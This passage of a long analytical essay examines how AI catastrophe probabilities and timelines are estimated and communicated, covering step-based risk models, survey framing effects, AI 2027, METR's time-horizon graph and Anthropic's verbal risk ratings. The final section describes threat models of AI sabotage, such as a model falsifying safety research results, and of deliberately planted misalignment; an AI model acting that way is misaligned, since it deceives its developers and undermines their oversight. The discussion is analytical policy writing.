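That is a fall of about a third with no new evidence about how dangerous AI is. Part of the fall is not reassuring, since it comes from simulations in which something else causes a catastrophe before AI can. Froolow did not claim to have built a better model than Carlsmith's. In the race, for instance, making AI safe is a single event, and Froolow doubted that it would work that way in practice.

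Another objection is that Carlsmith's model treats avoiding catastrophe as the default, since catastrophe occurs only if every step goes wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that this may bias readers towards low estimates, and suggests asking instead how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

The three-step example gives the opposite result if humanity survives only when three things go right, each with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 as before. The mean chance of survival is then 12.5%, and the risk of catastrophe is above 90% in seven cases out of eight. Froolow's conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore depends on the assumption that catastrophe needs a long run of failures.

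Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that anyone can write a complete list of steps. He examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four protections. AI might reach a technical limit, people might ban the dangerous research, the systems might have harmless goals, or people might be able to detect and disable harmful ones. Someone who knew nothing about these protections might give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, which would make the risk 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

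Grossi then points out that people will probably need well-behaved AI to detect harmful AI, so the fourth protection is weaker if the third has failed. Raising its chance of failure to 75% increases the total risk to 9.4%. Grossi calls this a rise of about 33%, but it is 50%. A fifth protection that nobody has thought of, also with a 50% chance of failing, would instead halve the original risk to 3.1%. Four such additional protections would reduce it to 0.4%.

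Economists often distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Grossi concludes that unknown protections create uncertainty, and that nobody can justify a number or even a range for the overall probability, only a number that depends on assumptions about the unknown part. His last calculation exaggerates the problem. Someone who gave all unknown protections together a 50% chance of working could divide them into four and keep the combined chance at 50% by giving each about a 16% chance. But the model gives no basis for choosing 50% in the first place, so his main point still holds. Unknown ways to fail could also raise the estimate.

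More importantly for policy, Grossi also argues that trying to ban dangerous research could drain money from the study of AI, leaving people with outdated methods of control if someone built a powerful system anyway. The risk therefore depends on what governments do, but officials cannot tell from a bare "10%" which policies the forecaster had in mind or how much a proposed law would reduce the risk. They need a clear counterfactual, as with the deaths in England's first lockdown.

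### How the question changes the answer

Even the numbers people enter into such models depend on how the question is asked. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison group for its large 2022 forecasting tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, FRI first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, from a coin landing tails (one in two) to a newborn becoming US president (one in 10 million). It then asked for their estimates in the form "1-in-X". The median was one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter about 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%. A 2% chance of losing £100bn would justify spending up to £2bn on protection, while a one in 30 million chance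 would justify about £3,300.

FRI changed the format and introduced the examples together, so the survey cannot show which caused the fall. People may favour whole numbers between 1 and 99 when they answer in percentages, and a list that includes very rare events may lead them to give smaller numbers. Showing a new group the same examples, expressed as percentages, would help separate the two effects.

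Experts may be less easily swayed. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an FRI employee suggested that most experts had already thought their views through, and that superforecasters were more fluent in probability than the public. This is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If a new format cut experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, a 3% risk would become about one in 3,300.

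AI researchers' forecasts can depend on how a question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers, and some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability, while others asked for its probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the researchers answered them differently. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant got one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One asked about AI advances in general, another only about a failure to control AI, and the third only about the next 100 years. A headline about "the chance of extinction" doesn't show which question the researchers answered.

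A summary can also change the meaning of an answer. FRI asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, then reported those shares as the probabilities that members gave to the scenarios. A critic explained in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* that someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress may personally think slow progress is much more or less likely than 30%. FRI reworded its report.

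### Whether policymakers should use these figures

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify its decisions to the people they burden, and that no current estimate of existential risk from AI gives it adequate grounds for doing so. They do not object to forecasting as research.

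An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe could be based on past cases, theory or personal judgement. An insurer can estimate accidents from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine records of small impacts with physics to estimate large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. Estimates therefore depend on personal judgement, and judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

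Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions would not settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. If those probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

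These numbers are so large because few of the imagined events are rare. A test made up entirely of very rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gave each of 300 such events a 1% chance and none happened, the forecasts would look doubtful, since that result would have only about a 5% chance of occurring if they were right. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

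Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Hickman works for the forecasting website Metaculus and used to work for FRI. She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, which raises the question "by how much?" They also favour policies that suit a range of estimates, but do not say what range.

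Hickman's best argument is that numbers show how people would respond to new evidence. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in 1,000 after a major AI-enabled cyberattack, which they consider 1% likely. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a risk of one in 1,000 implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. This slip in her example supports her case, since nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

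Her real example, the forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is weaker. In December 2021 the Metaculus community put the chance of Russia invading before 2023 at 34%. The figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a changing probability can be a useful warning about a war, but these forecasters could watch troops gather and soon learn whether they were right. People forecasting extinction by 2100 get much less feedback.

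The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, and neither position requires policymakers to trust a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and they want forecasters to explain their reasoning. Hickman thinks the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the events that might lead to a catastrophe.

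As with the contingency plan for faster AI progress, a minister can compare the estimates with the lowest risk that would justify a policy. If that threshold is 0.1%, the median estimates of both the superforecasters and the AI experts in FRI's tournament would justify the policy. At 1%, only the experts' median would, and at 5%, neither would. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high, an objection that is strongest against expensive restrictions.

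### Officials' use and the newest estimates

Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts, and they would reserve the term for people whose estimate was no more than roughly a thousandth of hers. Khan used the number to describe her attitude, not to weigh a precaution against the harm it might prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a wider pattern in which experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

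FRI says its forecasting research has informed AI companies' safety policies and work at American and British government agencies, and that it has advised senior US national security officials. It cannot share many of the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether those officials received a distribution, a median or a scenario.

FRI's latest figures are at least conditional. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it surveyed the LEAP panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimates under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

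| Catastrophe by the end of | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, while rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Unlike a single average, separate figures for the two let officials revise their view as they see which is happening. But each entry is a median, so the table shows neither how widely the experts disagreed nor the mean, which a cost-benefit calculation requires. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

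Another June 2026 study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports much higher estimates from 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. Even with practical safeguards, they put five kinds above 10% and all 24 above 5%, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. FRI's experts gave only a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly.

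Much of the gap may come from how the studies define a catastrophe. FRI's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that the MIT study's threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160bn in 2021 dollars, would have met the MIT study's financial criterion.

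## AI 2027 and the time-horizon graph: forecasts known by one number

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought an AI catastrophe much more likely if AI progresses rapidly, so governments also need forecasts of how fast it will progress. One of the best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Another is a graph of the length of the tasks AI can complete, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Both draw on technical work that gives wide ranges, but people often repeat only one number from each, a year from the story and a number of hours from the graph.

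### The model behind the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published the story AI 2027 in April 2025 with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They wanted to avoid vague claims, even though being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". AI development races ahead in one of the story's two endings and slows down in the other. Both endings start from roughly the same premises, so neither shows a world where the technology arrives a decade later.

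Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, and the authors had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. That May, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told *The New York Times* he had read it.

Few of those readers will have studied the five research appendices or the simulation code. The timelines appendix estimates when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extends METR's graph. It assumes that in early 2025 AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and that this length doubled every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Each forecaster then chose the task length that would mark a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland chose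 ten years.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve, and gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and about 40% to an accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach each threshold, counting a month of work as 167 hours. The ranges reflect only the interval for the doubling time.

| Task length that marks a superhuman coder | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
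|---|---|---|
| A month and a half of work | 45 months (25–90) | 29 months (16–59) |
| Ten years of work | 73 months (41–147) | 37 months (21–74) |

This part of the calculation alone gives dates from mid-2026 to mid-2037. The simulations also included AI speeding up research, which makes the dates earlier, and the time needed to make the system cheap, which makes them later. The other method estimated when AI would master a set of research tests, then added time for the gaps between those tests and real work.

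According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might have a poor framework or leave something out. James Nguyen recommends this kind of adjustment, but the original appendix barely explained Lifland's.

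### The most likely year and the median

When *AI 2027* was published, its title year was the mode of the authors' forecasts, the single most likely year. Their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added to the foreword in November 2025. The group takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 at publication, though it had been 2027 when the group began writing, and Lifland's was 2031.

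The mode, median and mean of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The other 45% is spread over later decades, with an average of 2045. The mode is then 2027, the median 2029 and the mean 2035, and a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 has an 80% chance of getting the year wrong.

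The choice of summary can change a decision. Suppose a government could set up an office to monitor advanced AI, but it would take two years to open. The office would have a 70% chance of opening before AGI arrives, but officials who took 2027 as the forecast would drop the idea because they would expect it to open too late. Officials who knew only the median of 2029 might make the opposite mistake and prepare nothing for the first two years, despite a 30% chance that AGI arrives in that time.

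A story shows more clearly than a distribution what order events might come in and how one could lead to another, so a minister can see which decisions would come first and what they would depend on. But each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. If a story has ten details, each with an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

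One solution is to write several stories and give each a probability. The invented forecaster could write one for arrival by the end of 2027 (30%), another for 2028–29 (25%) and a third for later (45%). The *International AI Safety Report* similarly describes four possible courses to 2030, but gives no probabilities. Three stories take longer to write and read than one, and they would probably attract fewer readers.

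### What happened when the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about the date throughout, and that both moved their estimates later during 2025.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
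| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

After the group released a new model in December 2025, *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The group's clarification, published in January 2026, listed errors in this and several other articles. Some reporters had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Some had compared the old mode with a new median, which made Kokotajlo's estimate seem to have moved by about three and a half years instead of two and a half. Some had attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the model's website that came from Lifland's settings.

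AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame for the second error because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. The reporters could have read more carefully, but the group had named its work after the mode and then discussed its new views mostly in medians. A reporter who compared the mode of the invented forecast with its median in the same way would announce a two-year delay, even though the forecaster had not changed her mind.

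A good forecast can change, as the impact probability of 2024 YR4 did, and the AI 2027 forecasts soon changed again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the story's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

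The largest change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's contribution. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027, and gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

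Three months earlier, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as METR estimated by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. But that estimate was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the true figure was near 1.3, the model's forecast was much less wrong.

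The November update gives several estimates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, and assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Its subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the range and the assumption, and "after all" will suggest to many readers that 2027 had been a firm forecast.

### A critic runs the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the timing model. He objected to some of its inputs, but much more to its structure. On the accelerating curve, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months, which never exceeds 45 however large *n* becomes. The curve therefore reaches an infinite task length less than four years after it starts. When he used it to calculate the task length in 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

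The curve's forecast also depends very little on how capable AI is at the start. If AI could initially only do tasks that take 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, the accelerating curve would reach tasks that take a month and a half only about 15 months later than before. When another reader made this change in the simulation itself, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

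A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and AI 2027 switched to a different method once AI reached the threshold. Its more serious flaw was setting the acceleration at 10% without justifying that number or varying it in the simulations, even though it was one of the most influential in the model. It also set the starting length at exactly 15 minutes, but this matters less because an error of a factor of two would shift the steady curve by only one doubling, or 4.5 months.

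Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He disagreed with much of it on method but accepted some points, and the revised model treated the acceleration as uncertain. He also agreed to drop one argument. AI 2027 had cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it as a reason to expect acceleration, but a shrinking delay makes past progress look faster than it was, so it should have counted against acceleration.

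The best defence of AI 2027 is that a flawed but concrete forecast is more useful than a vague one. The critic could find the infinite curve because the authors had published their code, and Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the story because it contained measurable predictions. A forecast such as "AI may transform society within decades" has no code to inspect and no measurable predictions to grade.

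This defence works well for specialists, who can repair the model or discard it. It is weaker for a policymaker who never opens the appendices, for whom the model mainly makes the year look more scientific. A government can act without the model if it only needs to know whether AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years, but if it needs to know whether it has two years or eight, it would depend on the parts of the model that the critic found weakest.

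The revised versions still have this problem. According to a note published by METR, plausible values for the acceleration in the December 2025 model can put the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from METR's graph. It is unclear what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They also began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

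### What METR's graph measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2026 METR's tests had about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

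Chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has an eight-hour horizon and β is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour one. If β is 0.5, the horizon is still eight hours, but the model reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less. The 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is therefore more useful to a buyer who needs reliable work.

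The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by *bootstrapping*. It draws a random sample of families of similar tasks, then of tasks within each family, then of attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If a few tasks strongly affect the estimate, samples that omit them will give very different horizons.

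The upper end is much further from the central estimate than the lower end because the tests contained few tasks long enough that the model failed them. The upper end is 11 times the lower end, a difference of about three and a half doublings. Horizons have been doubling every four to seven months, so the uncertainty about this model equals 14 months to two years of progress.

Readers of the graph can easily miss how uncertain its estimates are. For Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI found that the interval of 5 to 66 hours appeared when a reader hovered over the dot. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally, but the measurement was still enough for her to conclude in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the predictions she had made seven weeks earlier were much too conservative.

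### The misreadings METR corrected

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for people interested in policy, calls the time-horizon graph a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the workforce.

Early in 2026 METR published two explanations of what the number does not mean. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster, so the number does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. It also does not mean that a manager can hand over all two-hour tasks, because the AI may fail half of them and some jobs need a success rate above 98%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third,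 always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. The number applies mainly to tidy software tasks that a computer can mark. On tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

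Popular accounts drop most of these conditions. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The graph shows the length of tasks doubling, which is not the same as ability doubling. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. The difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on the graph.

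### How the analysis changes the answer

The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for most other choices. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which changed the estimated horizons of the same models. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the new set and had to estimate how long the rest would take them.

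In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' curves too shallow and so inflated their time horizons. The correction cut those horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how other reasonable choices would affect the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
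| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is the strangest because it gives the model a better record but a shorter horizon. When a model fails a few very easy tasks, the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which extends further into the long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

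All these results fall within the published interval, though the last is at its lower end. They are also all below 12 hours, so a reader who treats the dot as the middle of the plausible range may be overestimating the model. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) raised horizons by 28–47% by accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its times.

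The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even when a systematic error in people's times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task seem twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the slope, much as a shared error doesn't change the ranking of two reactor designs. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. One possible cause of such an error is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

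### Where the measure stands now

By May 2026 the tests were too easy to measure the best models, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on other evidence, including the model's poor choices in an open-ended research task.

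On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Its headline omits the success rate and the kind of work.

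METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon cannot describe a model that can do a week of programming but fails at choosing what to test.

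Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's graph hugely overstates the length of real tasks that AI models can complete. He compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform on real tasks inside the companies. Extrapolating METR's graph to September gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

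The extrapolation is not METR's own measurement, and if some of the companies' tasks were impossible for anyone, no model could reach 80% on them. But such a gap fits METR's warning that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between types of work. Naam's data is therefore better evidence against reading the graph as a measure of ordinary office work than against the graph itself. It also weakens the case for forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, to the extent that they assume progress on tidy tasks will carry over to untidy ones.

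Longer tests may not solve this. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one contributor thought METR might soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours. The productivity measurement would be more useful to a government worried about AI speeding up AI development.

### What a story hides and what a graph hides

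The AI 2027 story leaves out the other dates its authors thought possible. A reader who finishes it, including both endings, still cannot tell whether they gave 2027 a probability of 20% or 90%. The time-horizon graph shows many models and a trend, but its dots don't show how uncertain each estimate is or what the hours mean. The intervals are available to anyone who looks for them.

The missing intervals matter little to a reader who wants to know how fast AI is improving, because the slope barely depends on them, but they matter a great deal to a regulator who sets a threshold. If a law required extra safety checks for models with a horizon above eight hours, Claude Opus 4.5 would be exempt based on its central estimate, even though its interval runs from less than a quarter of the threshold to more than twice it. The regulator would do better to require checks whenever the upper end of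 the interval exceeds eight hours, or to use a different test.

The more common mistake is about the definition of the time horizon, and drawing the intervals more boldly would not correct it. A minister who thinks that AI can do "a week's worth of human work" will misjudge its effect on jobs even if the week has an error bar. The sentence that reports the number has to include the definition: "In METR's tests, this model completes about half of the software tasks that take a newcomer to the project a week." AI 2027 needs an equally short addition, such as "We think 2027 is the most likely year, but it will probably happen later." Its authors believed this in April 2025 and could have said it on the first page.

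## AI developers' risk reports: "very low" or a number

Companies that build advanced AI have to judge how dangerous their own models are, and they usually publish their judgments in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued long risk reports since October 2025, including one of 186 pages in August 2026. It sets out the evidence in detail and summarises it in ratings such as "very low" or "low". These ratings are easy to repeat, but a minister who wants to weigh the risk against the cost of a safeguard has to guess what probability each one stands for.

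### How the ratings changed

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on *sabotage*, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic added an update in April for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published a second full report in August. By then it was writing about *misalignment*, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers would reject.

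| Date | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | "Very low" |
| February 2026 | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Help with new types of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
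| April 2026 | Misalignment, with Claude Mythos Preview in use | "Very low", but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |

The qualifiers soon disappear in summaries. Directly below its February ratings, Anthropic wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", using one word for all four ratings. This wording also treats "very low" as a kind of "low", much as the IPCC's likelihood terms overlap. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the August change as a rise from "very low" to "low". "Very low" was February's rating for automated research, while the rating for sabotage had ended with "but not negligible".

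### A rating without a scale

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewed the August edition section by section. He knew of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", so he expected any conclusion to be "kind of vibey". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rulebook for managing catastrophic risk, requires an overall risk assessment in every report but sets no scale for it.

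The same policy is precise about what models can do. One threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and a footnote gives the arithmetic: if normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic can therefore check whether it has crossed that threshold, but it can't check in the same way whether it has met the policy's broader aim of keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low". The wording also has practical consequences, because Anthropic must publish extra analysis if it both judges the industry-wide risk to be "high" and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too.

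In the pilot report, Anthropic said it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to reach "a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". This is a good reason not to publish a figure such as 0.37%, but a weaker reason to publish no figures, since a company whose staff disagree can report the range of their estimates, as the forecasting surveys do.

In the February report, Anthropic said it was most concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that likelihood is otherwise 10%, and sabotage would raise it to 15%. A 1% chance of such sabotage then adds one in 2,000 to the risk of catastrophe, and a 0.01% chance adds one in 200,000. Many people would call both chances "very low", but for a disaster that would kill 800 million people, the first adds 400,000 expected deaths and the second adds 4,000.

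A reader also needs to know whose risk the rating describes and over what period. Anthropic applied "very low but not negligible" both to the risk its own systems add and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1%, ten times the risk from a single developer. The February summary table gives no period. If "very low" meant 0.1% for each four-month gap between reports, the risk over ten years would be about 3%.

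Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. In August, Anthropic divided misalignment into several types and rated each one. It judged it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment would affect a model's behaviour widely without anyone noticing, and "somewhat likely" that Anthropic could prevent the resulting catastrophe. On the IPCC's scale, which Anthropic does not use, "very unlikely" means anything up to 10%. If "somewhat likely" means slightly better than even, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe could be almost 5% on that scale, but would be about 0.01% if "very unlikely" means one in 5,000.

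Mowshowitz found a contradiction in Anthropic's ratings, even without numbers. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately planted misalignment as "low", so the overall risk, which includes it, could not be "very low", whatever Anthropic concluded about accidental misalignment. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". He and Anthropic may expect different things to happen, or they may expect much the same and use the words differently. If both gave a number, readers could at least tell which.

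Describing a risk in words has some advantages. Readers are less likely to imagine that "very low" came from an exact calculation, whereas the 1975 reactor study gave numerical error ranges that reviewers later found far too narrow. Anthropic's April wording, "higher than for previous models", was also useful because it shows the direction of change. But like RAND's trends for global threats, it does not show how much the risk has changed.

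### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic attributed the August increase to incidents in cybersecurity tests. In an explanation quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It chose "low" because it had become less certain.

This can be consistent. Suppose there was a 95% chance in February that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and the risk was 0.01%, and a 5% chance that it was flawed and the risk was 1%. The mean risk was then about 0.06%. Suppose also that incidents like these are four times as likely if the reasoning is flawed. After they occur, the chance of a flaw rises from 5% to about 17%, and the mean risk triples to 0.18%. The reasoning is still probably sound and the most likely risk is still 0.01%, but anyone paying for protection should now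 pay three times as much.

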